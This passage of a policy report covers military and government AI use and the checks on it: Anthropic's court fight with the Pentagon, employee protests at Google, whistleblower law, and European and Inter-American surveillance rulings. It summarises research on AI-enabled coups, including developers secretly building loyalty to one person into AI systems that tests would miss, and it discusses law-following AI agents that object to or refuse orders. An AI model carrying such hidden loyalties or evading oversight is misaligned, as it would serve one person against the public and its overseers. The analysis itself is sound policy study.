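On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's petition as saying that the majority gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's ruling and the D.C. Circuit's own precedents.

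The argument about precedent looks promising. On 18 August, five weeks before it ruled against Anthropic, the D.C. Circuit held that the department should have shown another firm, Hesai, the unclassified evidence against it and let it reply before labelling it a "Chinese military company". It would be odd if an American company with a Top Secret clearance were entitled to less. The majority would presumably answer that the matter was urgent, but the department gave itself six months to stop using Claude, which weakens that answer.

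Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians also asked the court to hear it, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to do so.

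In the California case, the government appealed Lin's temporary order in April to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. An appeal against her final judgment would also go to the Ninth Circuit. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin while the D.C. Circuit stood by its majority's ruling, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to hear the dispute.

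The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and expected to move the rest that month, Constantin reports. Even if Anthropic won completely on appeal, it would not regain that work, because no court has ordered the department to buy Claude.

### Whether suppliers should have a say

The government argues that voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces within the law, whereas nobody elected Anthropic. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, made the argument more carefully. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor supplying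 something essential and then reserving control over lawful uses of it.

The best evidence for this view is Michael's account of a meeting in December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told him that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the restrictions. Lin treated this as an offer to relax a fixed ban, and found no sign that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. Both descriptions can be true, because granting exceptions by phone would make the ban more flexible but would also have an executive making a military decision during an operation. Writing the exceptions into the contract would avoid this.

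Anthropic argues that a supplier may refuse the government's terms. Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it stop using Anthropic's products. Such a refusal deprives elected officials of only one product, and Hegseth had told the company that there were many other vendors. But if the punishment for refusing is losing its other customers, a company is not free to refuse.

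This argument gets weaker as the product gets harder to replace. If the military could not do without one company's model, that company's refusal would work as a veto, whatever its intentions. Congress is the right body to deal with that situation. It could pass a law that compels supply and sets the price and the safeguards, or it could ban mass surveillance with AI. If it banned both disputed uses, an "all lawful uses" clause would exclude them too, and Anthropic would have had no reason to insist on its own exclusions.

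Critics of Anthropic are right that a company's self-imposed limits are a poor substitute for such a law. Anthropic's leaders could abandon the ban on surveillance at any time, as they had already abandoned most of their other restrictions. But the right to refuse doesn't depend on how well the refusal protects the public. If a printing firm refuses to produce a government leaflet, even for bad reasons, the government may do no more than take its business elsewhere.

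The outside briefs in the D.C. Circuit suggest that many people shared the worry about punishment. Fifteen supported Anthropic, including briefs from retired military leaders, 149 former judges, staff of two rival AI companies, and Alan Rozenshtein, the scholar of surveillance intermediaries. Only Thayer's supported the government. However, the briefs reflect only the opinions of people who file them, and several of the groups sell to the government, so they had their own reasons to want limits on its power over suppliers.

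### What a vendor can rely on now

If Lin's ruling stands, the government cannot punish a vendor for criticising it, and usually has to give a domestic company notice before labelling it a danger. Because these rules protect speech and reputation, they give vendors a strange incentive to refuse contract terms publicly. A vendor that does so can claim retaliation, while one that refuses in a private email has a weaker claim, although it could still argue that it does not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk.

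Neither ruling gives a vendor any power over how the government uses its product. The department can still demand an "any lawful use" clause from every bidder and turn away those who object. A vendor that gets a restriction into its contract still has to detect breaches, which Anthropic had no means of doing. According to Constantin, a presidential memorandum in June also barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on unless the government approves.

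She adds that a European company in the same position could rely only on its contract, because the AI Act exempts military uses. It would have no designation to challenge and no regulator to complain to.

The Americans whom Anthropic said it wanted to protect from surveillance were not parties to either case. Neither court had to decide whether the law allows the government to use AI to surveil them, and the department can ask the next vendor for the same terms.

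## Refusal and disclosure by employees

The Department of War needs engineers to build and maintain an AI model and officials to use it, whichever vendor it chooses. Either group can refuse to take part or tell outsiders what is happening. The engineers have rare skills and can often find another job, but the law barely protects them if they protest against what a customer does. Officials have more legal protection and usually know more about how their agency uses its software, but the agency can replace most of them.

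### Google and Project Maven

In April 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to use software to identify people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage, because drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early supplier. Employees leaked this to the press, which reported it in March 2018.

By April more than 3,000 employees had signed a petition against the contract. According to Fortune (2018), the petition asked Google to cancel the work and promise never to "build warfare technology". About a dozen people resigned, which Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) described as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, said the company would not renew the contract. The petition had more than 4,000 signatures by then, according to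 Bloomberg News' *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018). Google also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. In October it withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract, as *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) recounts.

The protest changed Google much more than it changed Maven. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project, Kraus (2026) writes that Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. The military kept using the algorithms, which another company maintained, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Amazon and Microsoft took over the analysis of drone footage, and Palantir built the platform that became the Maven Smart System.

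Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Its executives wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" (Fortune, 2025). Fourteen months later, the company agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". By then, Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in the first month of the war on Iran, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

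One member of the Maven team believes the protest led to deaths. He argued that better software would have prevented the 2021 American drone strike in Kabul that killed ten Afghan civilians, if Google's staff had not delayed the project. Kraus accepts that AI can spot civilians whom people miss, but considers its overall effect on civilian deaths unclear. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven's targeting reduced harm. The accusation looks weak, since more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong and the military could keep using Google's algorithms after Google left. But if the protest delayed Maven so little, it can't have prevented many strikes either.

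### Dismissals at Google and Microsoft

Later protesters faced harsher consequences. In April 2024 Google employees occupied offices in New York and California over Project Nimbus, the company's cloud contract with Israel. Google called the police and dismissed 28 people, and further dismissals brought the total to about 50 by the organisers' count. The company said they had disrupted colleagues' work, and it continued with the contract.

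Microsoft dismissed several employees in 2024 and 2025 who had protested its work for the Israeli military. Some had interrupted company events, and two joined a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith, in August 2025. A month later, Smith announced that Microsoft had cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit. The protests probably added to the pressure, but Smith credited the Guardian's reporting, which drew partly on sources inside Microsoft. The employees who talked to reporters seem to have achieved more than those who occupied the office, and most of them were harder to identify and dismiss.

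A company can reasonably discipline employees who take over an executive's office. Quieter protesters also have little legal protection. American labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but it is far from clear that this protection extends to protests about how a customer uses the company's product.

### The letters of 2026

When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter in support of Anthropic. The letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asked their own companies to keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. It had more than 200 signatures on 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and nearly 900 by 10 March, according to Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back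 Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026).

Hours after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed, OpenAI signed its own deal. Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, resigned. After staff protests and a customer boycott, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued, 37 employees of Google and OpenAI filed a court brief in its support. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* notes that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was among them. The employees argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness. The D.C. Circuit's docket lists another brief that employees of the two companies filed that week. Anthropic won in California and lost in Washington,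 so the briefs were not decisive.

In April, news leaked that Google was about to sign a deal, and close to 600 employees signed a letter opposing it. The total later reached about 1,000. IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed* reports that 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly. The employees asked Google to "reject any classified workloads", arguing that the company could not otherwise guarantee that its AI would cause no serious harm. Their argument is sound, because a vendor can see very little of what happens on a secret network.

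Google signed the contract anyway. Its terms say the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites legal experts who say these terms put no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. One of them added that Google must remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use the government wants.

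Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had tried to get better terms. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes how he sent the laboratory's chief executive 25 pages of contract language and oversight mechanisms. Senior policy staff never replied, and he learned of the deal from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. He believes Dean could have stopped it by threatening to leave. This can't be tested, and Google also had to consider what the government had just done to Anthropic. Dean left in August, but an update to *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) acknowledges that no public information connects his departure with the deal.

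Turner resigned in June. A Google director resigned the same month, according to *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer in London, followed in October. She had stopped working the day after Google announced the contract, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Resignations spread over months put less pressure on a company than a dozen in a few weeks, and they remove the people most likely to object next time.

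### What made protest work

| | Google, 2018 | Google, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | More than 4,000, about 5% of the workforce | About 1,000, roughly 0.5% |
| What the company had to give up | One contract, by not renewing it | A new deal covering its main AI models |
| How staff found out | Leaks, then months of open argument | A leak shortly before signing; many never heard of the deal |
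| Cost of refusing | Lost revenue | Lost revenue, and possibly a designation like Anthropic's |
| Result | Google left the project | Google signed |

The percentages compare the signatures with the total staff of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which has more than doubled since 2018. Belfield attributes the success of early protests by AI workers to a shared culture and to bargaining power, since few people had their skills and many companies wanted them. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs have since weakened that bargaining power. She also said that Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018, which made organising harder.

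Scarce skills can't explain the whole difference. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), DeepMind's researchers are still so hard to replace that the laboratory has had no layoffs in years. Yet they got no binding limit into the contract. Timing and the consequences of refusing probably mattered more. In 2018 Google could satisfy its staff by letting a single contract lapse, but in 2026 it would have had to refuse a customer that had just tried to cut another company off from the whole federal government. Publicity also helped in 2018. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, the leak and the press reports came before the open letter, so the signers were adding to a public scandal.

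DeepMind's London staff are trying to make their influence permanent through a union. Fortune (2026) reports 98% support for the attempt in a vote of Communication Workers Union members there, which excluded staff who had not joined. In May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily. In November two unions asked a government arbitration committee to allow a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, such as technology that helps governments kill civilians indiscriminately. DeepMind replies that a union may negotiate only over matters such as hours and holidays, and British law supports the company, because compulsory recognition covers only pay, hours and holidays. A right to refuse would need the company's agreement, which the staff might get by threatening to strike.

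Liguori also published her employment contract, which bars researchers for life from criticising DeepMind. Steinhorn reports that the company is looking to amend the clause. The freedom to speak may matter more than the right to refuse, because it lets former employees warn people outside the company.

### Legal protection for public servants

On paper, most US federal employees can disclose wrongdoing without losing their jobs. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, as amended, protects those who reveal what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, gross waste or mismanagement, an abuse of authority, or a substantial danger to public health or safety. They can go to the press unless the information is classified or a statute forbids its release.

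Since 2017 the law has also barred agencies from punishing an employee for refusing an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation. Read literally, this protects employees only if they are right about the order, whereas those who disclose wrongdoing need only a reasonable belief that it occurred. An official who doubts that a face-scanning programme is lawful is therefore safer reporting it than refusing to run it.

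Employees who suffer retaliation can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, and the Merit Systems Protection Board can order their agency to reinstate them. President Trump dismissed the head of the office early in 2025, and for about half of that year the board had too few members to decide cases. Employees' protection depends on these two bodies, whose leaders have little job security themselves.

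German law treats refusal as a last resort. Civil servants are personally responsible for the legality of what they do, so an official who doubts an order must follow a procedure called remonstration:

1. The official raises the objection with their immediate superior.
2. If the superior insists, the official takes it to the next level up.
3. If that person confirms the order, in writing on request, the official must carry it out but is no longer responsible for it.
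4. The official must still refuse if the order would violate human dignity or is recognisably a criminal offence.

This procedure keeps the administration working when a junior official misreads the law, and it leaves a record of who insisted on the order. But the objection stays inside the hierarchy, and most officials who object will end up carrying out the order. A 2023 statute that implements an EU directive lets German employees report breaches to an outside office and bans retaliation. It allows them to go public only in limited circumstances, for instance when the outside office has failed to act.

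Neither country's statute fully covers the people who know most about surveillance. The American statute excludes the CIA, the NSA and other intelligence agencies. Their staff can take an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general, and separate rules forbid reprisals. But they can't ask a court to enforce those rules, and they have no comparable protection for refusing an order. Anyone who gives classified information to a newspaper risks prison, and American courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence. Germany's 2023 statute excludes information from the intelligence services. Their staff may write directly to the parliamentary panel that oversees the services, and their superiors may not punish them for it. This channel is better than the American one because it doesn't go through an official whom the president can dismiss.

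### Warnings from inside two governments

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the Dutch benefits department, wrote a memo about parents whose childcare allowance the department had stopped. She concluded that the department had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice and, by her account, stopped involving her in the matter. That August the National Ombudsman also recommended compensating the same group, without success. Parliament did not see the memo until 2020, shortly before the childcare benefits scandal brought down the government. In December 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents.

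Whistleblower law would not have helped Palmen much, because her problem was that nobody had to answer her. Australia's government lawyers had the same problem when their warning about Robodebt was dropped from the Cabinet proposal. A better rule would require managers who override legal advice to give written reasons and send a copy to an outside inspectorate. Lawyers might then write more cautiously, which is a real drawback, but the rule is still worthwhile where a system can take money from thousands of people.

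An American disclosure became public much sooner. In August 2025 Charles Borges, the chief data officer of the Social Security Administration, told the Office of Special Counsel and members of Congress that staff from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had put a copy of a database with records on more than 300 million people on a cloud server without independent security controls. The agency replied that the data was in a secure environment. Borges left his job days later and said the agency had forced him out.

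In January 2026 the Justice Department admitted in court that DOGE staff at the agency had shared data through an outside server that the agency had not approved. The admission corrected the government's earlier assurances to the court but did not settle Borges's claim about the cloud copy. His disclosure shows why technical staff matter as witnesses, since no citizen could have noticed the copy and an inspector would have had to know where to look.

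### When fewer people have to cooperate

All these people could object because the government needed their labour. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove that need. A leader who wants to seize power illegally has always depended on soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom may refuse, but would need far fewer of them if AI systems could do their work. The leader could also have the systems built to obey one person, or a developer could secretly build in such a loyalty in a way that tests would miss. The paper is about coups, which are an extreme case, but an agency that wants to spy on its critics also depends on staff who may refuse.

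Military targeting already shows a smaller version of this change. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an assessment of exercises in which an Army corps used Maven with about 20 people in its targeting cell. That cell matched the performance of one from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had drawn on more than 2,000 people.

Suppose each person involved in an unlawful operation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disclosing it. The chance that at least one person does so is about 86% with 2,000 people and 2% with 20. Real people influence each other, and most of the 2,000 would have seen only a small part of the operation, so the true difference is probably smaller. The people who remain may also have less time to object. Kraus quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with Maven's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

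Large staffs often go along with abuses, as the Dutch benefits department did. AI systems can keep a complete log of their instructions, which human subordinates rarely do, so an inspector might find it easier to reconstruct an unlawful order. But somebody has to require the log and stop the agency from deleting it, whereas a large staff provides some chance of a leak without anyone planning for it.

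### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

If software takes over the work of officials, it could also take over their duty to refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks on their own, should obey their users only within the law. Developers would train the agents to refuse actions that break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and legislation would impose legal duties directly on the agents without giving them rights. The proposal focuses on high-stakes settings, above all government, where the threat of later punishment is weak because officials often have immunity and prosecutors belong to the same executive branch.

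A government that asks for "any lawful use" has little reason to reject an AI agent that would do anything lawful. In practice, though, the government may want fewer refusals of any kind. The Intercept reported in September 2026 that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for AI designed to rarely refuse.

The harder problem is who decides what is illegal. If the agent follows the government's lawyers, it will do whatever they approve. In 2002, Justice Department lawyers approved CIA interrogation methods in a memo that the department later withdrew. If the agent follows the vendor's reading of the law, the vendor gets something close to the veto that Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking. Court rulings are the obvious standard, but many surveillance programmes never reach a court, and two courts disagreed about the government's treatment of Anthropic. O'Keefe and his colleagues reduce the problem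 by starting with core laws, but leave much of it for later research.

The proposal also does not address harmful uses that are legal. US agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and analyse it, which legal experts told Nolan can amount to mass surveillance. A law-following agent would do this analysis, whereas a human analyst might resign or talk to a senator. The agent could also miss an unlawful task that was split into harmless-looking requests, and an agency could retrain the model until it complied.

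Outright refusal by an AI agent would suit only flagrant cases, such as an order to fire on peaceful protesters or falsify an election count. For doubtful orders, Germany's procedure for civil servants is a better model. The agent would state its objection, wait for a named official to confirm the order in writing, then carry it out and send the record to an inspector outside the agency. Emergencies would have a faster procedure. A mistaken objection would delay a lawful operation but not stop it, and the official who insisted would have to explain the decision to an inspector they could not dismiss.

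## International human rights courts and bodies

A government cannot dismiss an international court's judges or ask parliament to undo their ruling, but the court depends on the state it has ruled against to carry out the ruling.

### How much force each body has

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, has the strongest powers of these bodies. It interprets EU law for 27 states, and national judges must set aside a national law that conflicts with its interpretation. If a government still doesn't comply, the European Commission can sue it and ask the court to fine it.

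The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, hears complaints against members of the Council of Europe. Its judgments bind the losing state, but it can't strike down a law. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights does similar work for about twenty countries in Latin America and the Caribbean. The United States and Canada have not accepted its jurisdiction.

The UN Human Rights Committee, a group of eighteen experts, issues "views" on complaints about civil and political rights. Many governments treat these views as advice, and neither Britain nor the United States allows individuals to complain to the committee. UN special rapporteurs are unpaid experts who investigate and report on a subject. They can criticise a government or send a brief to a court, but nobody has to act on what they write.

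### How a case reaches Strasbourg

Applicants to the European Court of Human Rights must first use every domestic appeal that could realistically help them. They then have four months to apply. A single judge rejects most applications as inadmissible. For the rest, the court asks the government to respond, and seven judges usually decide the case. Either side can then ask for a rehearing by the Grand Chamber, which has seventeen judges and accepts few cases.

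After a final judgment against a state, the Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of all member states, supervises the state's response. The UK government's *Responding to human rights judgments* explains that the state submits action plans until the committee is satisfied and closes the case. Governments therefore decide whether another government has complied, though specialist staff advise them.

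The court aims to decide cases within three years, but complicated ones often take longer. The dates below come from two cases about surveillance.

| Stage | *Glukhin v. Russia* | *Big Brother Watch v. UK* |
|---|---|---|
| Application | January 2020 | September 2013 (the first of three) |
| Court asks the government to respond | June 2021 | January 2014 |
| Judgment by seven judges | July 2023 | September 2018 |
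| Grand Chamber judgment | None | May 2021 |
| Supervision ends | Russia does not cooperate | December 2024 |

The British case took more than eleven years from the first application to the end of supervision. Software changes much faster, so a Strasbourg judgment will often be about a system the agency has already replaced.

### Glukhin and the Moscow underground

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who was facing up to five years in prison over peaceful protests. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) describes how an anti-extremism police unit found pictures of Glukhin's protest on the messaging service Telegram. Within two days the unit had his name and address, and officers arrested him at an underground station a week after the protest.

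A Moscow court fined him about €283. Russian law lets people protest alone without notifying the authorities unless they use a "quickly (de)assembled object", and the court decided the cardboard figure was one.

Glukhin couldn't prove that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law didn't require them to record its use. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Glukhin v. Russia* (2021), an early summary of his complaint, officers told him that he was on a wanted list and that the cameras had identified him. The government later denied that he was on the list but did not answer when the judges asked whether the police had used facial recognition.

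The judges inferred that the police had used facial recognition, because nothing else explained how officers had identified a stranger so quickly from pictures that didn't name him. The government had also defended the arrest by citing a decree on cameras in the underground that can identify people, which the judges read as an implicit admission.

This reasoning may be the most useful part of the judgment for other claimants. In *Clapper*, the American surveillance case, the claimants lost because secrecy kept them from proving that anyone had intercepted their messages. The Strasbourg court instead counted the lack of records against the state. But Glukhin had at least been arrested, and the judges could draw an inference from that.

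The court found that the conviction breached Glukhin's freedom of expression, since he had protested peacefully and obstructed nobody, and that the use of facial recognition breached his right to private life. The judges had "strong doubts" about the quality of the law, which allowed the police to process biometric data in connection with any judicial proceedings, however trivial, but they decided the privacy claim on necessity. They held that live facial recognition needs the highest level of justification and that such a minor offence did not justify its use. The court awarded him €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs.

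In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the court ruled only on the way the police had treated Glukhin. As Cocito (2024) points out, it did not hold that facial recognition is unlawful in itself. A 2020 report by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, which the judges quoted at length, had gone further, noting doubts that police could ever justify using the technology at peaceful protests. The narrower ruling is defensible, because a case about a protester with a cardboard figure is a poor test of what police may do about a suspected bomber. But it also lets every other government argue that its own rules are better than Russia's.

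The judgment had no effect in Moscow. The Council of Europe had expelled Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia ceased to be bound by the Convention that September. The court could still rule on earlier events, but the Russian government had stopped replying to it, and a Russian law of June 2022 rules out enforcing judgments that became final after the expulsion. By then Moscow had more than 220,000 surveillance cameras, and it had been adding live facial recognition to the whole network since before the pandemic ended.

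The Glukhin judgment did not deter Hungary either, although Hungary remained a member of the Council of Europe. In March 2025 its parliament allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended banned Pride marches, a minor offence much like Glukhin's.

### Big Brother Watch and bulk interception

Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 suggested that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was copying huge volumes of internet traffic from undersea cables. Campaign groups, journalists and others complained to Strasbourg. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the Grand Chamber accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk to protect national security. It then set out what the state must do at each stage, which it called "end-to-end safeguards":

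- A body independent of the government must authorise the operation at the outset, knowing its purpose and which cables or routes the agency is likely to tap.
- The authorisation must at least name the categories of "selectors", the search terms that pick out messages for analysts.
- If a selector belongs to an identifiable person, such as an email address, the agency must record why it needs it, and someone else in the agency must approve it first.
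- An independent supervisor must be able to check every stage, from the choice of cables to deletion.
- Anyone who suspects interception must be able to complain to an independent body that can order the agency to stop and to destroy data.

Britain's old law failed the first three requirements because a minister alone approved the warrants, the applications did not list categories of selectors, and analysts could add a person's email address as a selector without prior approval. The court also found that the law did not adequately protect journalists' confidential material.

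The British and Dutch governments had argued that having to justify selectors in a warrant would seriously hamper their agencies. In an important concession, the court only required warrants to identify categories of selectors. *UK*, a response by the free speech group ARTICLE 19, welcomed the finding against Britain but argued that the decision did not go far enough.

Britain complied, at least formally. The Council of Europe's *United Kingdom*, a notice from December 2024, lists the changes that persuaded the Committee of Ministers to close the case. They include the double lock on warrants and a rule that a second person must confirm an analyst's decision to target an identifiable individual for the first time. A 2024 order also requires the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to approve searches meant to find confidential journalistic material or a journalist's source.

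Parliament had introduced the double lock five years before the Grand Chamber's judgment, after Snowden's leaks and several domestic inquiries, so not all of this resulted from the ruling. The Strasbourg case probably did more for journalists and for the checks on selectors.

The safeguards only partly fit AI. They are strictest when an analyst enters a particular person's email address, but a model that ranks messages by meaning could put that person's messages at the top without anyone entering the address. The court treated selection as critical because it determines what an analyst can read, and that reasoning would support extending the rule to such models. However, the court has not yet had to decide whether choosing a model counts as choosing a selector.

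### The passenger data ruling

Airlines in the EU must send passengers' booking details, known as passenger name records or PNR, to a police unit in each country. The unit's software compares them with databases of wanted people and with criteria meant to indicate terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's version of this system in 2017, and the Belgian Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret the EU directive behind it.

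The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022) upheld the EU's Passenger Name Record Directive but read strict limits into it. When police units screen passengers against set criteria, they may not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention or review. A person must check every match, because the software produced a fairly substantial number of false alarms in 2018 and 2019. The authorities must also ensure that passengers can understand how the criteria and the software work, so they can decide whether to sue.

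If engineers train a model on old bookings and freeze it, and an official approves its criteria, a government could argue that the ban doesn't apply because the model no longer changes by itself. The duty to explain would then be the bigger obstacle, because a passenger can understand "paid in cash for a one-way ticket" but not several thousand numerical weights.

Governments may keep all passengers' data for six months, but may keep a passenger's data longer only if there is objective evidence that the passenger poses a risk. They may screen all flights within the EU only when they face a genuine terrorist threat, and a court or another independent body must be able to review whether that threat exists.

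In October 2023 the Belgian Constitutional Court's *Judgment 131/2023* (2023) applied the EU Court of Justice's ruling. It repeated the ban on self-learning systems, stopped the intelligence services from using passenger data for general monitoring, and annulled access to the data without independent approval. But it let Belgium keep screening all travel within the EU, including trains and buses. The judges reasoned that the terrorist threat was still genuine, given the country's central position and the many international institutions there. They told the legislature to review this within three years, so an exception that the EU court had tied to a particular threat can last for years.

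Other governments looked for ways around the limits. Agence Europe's *Application of PNR Directive to intra-EU flights* reports that several complained about having to choose particular flights, and that the Czech presidency of the EU's Council suggested exploring "viable alternatives" that might comply with the judgment. In November 2022 members of the European Parliament told the Commission they worried about attempts to circumvent it, and the Commission assured them that governments wanted to comply (Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply*).

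The MEPs had reason to worry. Almost three years after the ruling, the European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) found "a substantial lack of implementation efforts" across the member states. The board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, made recommendations on flights, retention and independent approval, but none on self-learning systems, so outsiders know much less about whether police units respect the ban on them.

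Governments may also change the rules that the court interpreted. Statewatch's *EU member states want to expand police surveillance of travel* describes proposals to create a new legal basis for using the data in border management, avoiding the current restriction to terrorism and serious crime. A French proposal would use the data to detect benefit fraud. These plans would need better evidence than the current system offers. According to Heise's *Surveillance of travel routes*, Germany analysed 548 million records in 2024, which led to 1,525 arrests, or one for about every 360,000 records. The total doesn't show how many of those arrests, if any, prevented serious harm.

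Belgium's rules on phone and internet records followed a similar course. Berthélémy and Lund (2026) write in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention* that Belgian judges annulled two successive laws after rulings from the EU Court of Justice. A third law, passed in 2022, requires companies to keep data only in targeted areas, but the two campaigners say the criteria cover almost the entire country. The EU court is now considering that law too.

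### The UN's brief in the SyRI case

A UN expert with no power over the Dutch government may have helped end SyRI, the government's system for detecting welfare fraud. In 2019 Philip Alston, then the special rapporteur on extreme poverty, sent a brief to the court in The Hague that was hearing the case. He argued that the government was subjecting whole poor neighbourhoods to scrutiny that it did not apply to richer ones.

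The judges shared that concern, but they based their ruling on the right to private life, which the claimants had raised themselves. Nobody can tell how much the brief influenced the ruling, but it gave the judges an outside view of how such systems affect poor people, at almost no cost to the claimants.

UN reports that a government ignores can still influence court judgments that bind it. In *Glukhin*, the European Court of Human Rights quoted the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights' report. UN experts can also intervene in cases directly, as the special rapporteur on freedom of expression did in *Big Brother Watch*.

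### A right to see intelligence files

The Inter-American Court has gone further than the European Court of Human Rights on access to files. In a 2023 judgment it held Colombia responsible for decades of persecution of CAJAR, a lawyers' collective whose members the intelligence services had spied on. It recognised a separate right to "informational self-determination", which lets people find out what data the state holds on them and have it corrected or deleted, and it applied this right to intelligence archives. Colombia may still withhold some information for security reasons, but must justify doing so.

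The right could cover a risk score as easily as a typed report, although the case was not about AI. It could also give targets of surveillance the evidence they need to sue. However, the lawyers waited more than twenty years for the ruling, and officials would still make the initial decision about which files were too sensitive to disclose.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It calls the treaty the first legally binding one of its kind, and countries outside Europe can join. The treaty covers AI used by public authorities and by companies acting on their behalf. Governments that join must:

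- assess the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law before and during use, and consider banning uses that are incompatible with them;
- document systems that could significantly affect people's rights, and give those people enough information to contest a decision;
- provide a way to complain;
- have an independent body oversee compliance.

Under the Council of Europe's AI treaty, a government can either apply the treaty's principles directly to companies that are not working for the state or take "other appropriate measures". The entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database shows that the EU chose the first option, through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose the second. Governments have no such choice about their own agencies, so the treaty is stricter on public bodies than on business.

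The treaty is much weaker on security. Governments don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although these activities must still respect international law. National defence isn't covered at all. The treaty therefore adds little oversight of intelligence agencies. It creates no court and gives individuals no right to complain to an international body. Governments report to a conference of the countries that have joined.

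The treaty had 21 signatories by 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), but signing only commits a government to consider ratifying. It takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified, including at least three Council of Europe members. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, and the latest entry in the Dutch register, from 29 June, shows no other ratification. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, and its member states are joining through it instead of separately, so the three required ratifications have to come from Council of Europe members outside the EU, such as Britain, Norway or Switzerland.

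### Do these bodies bind only the willing?

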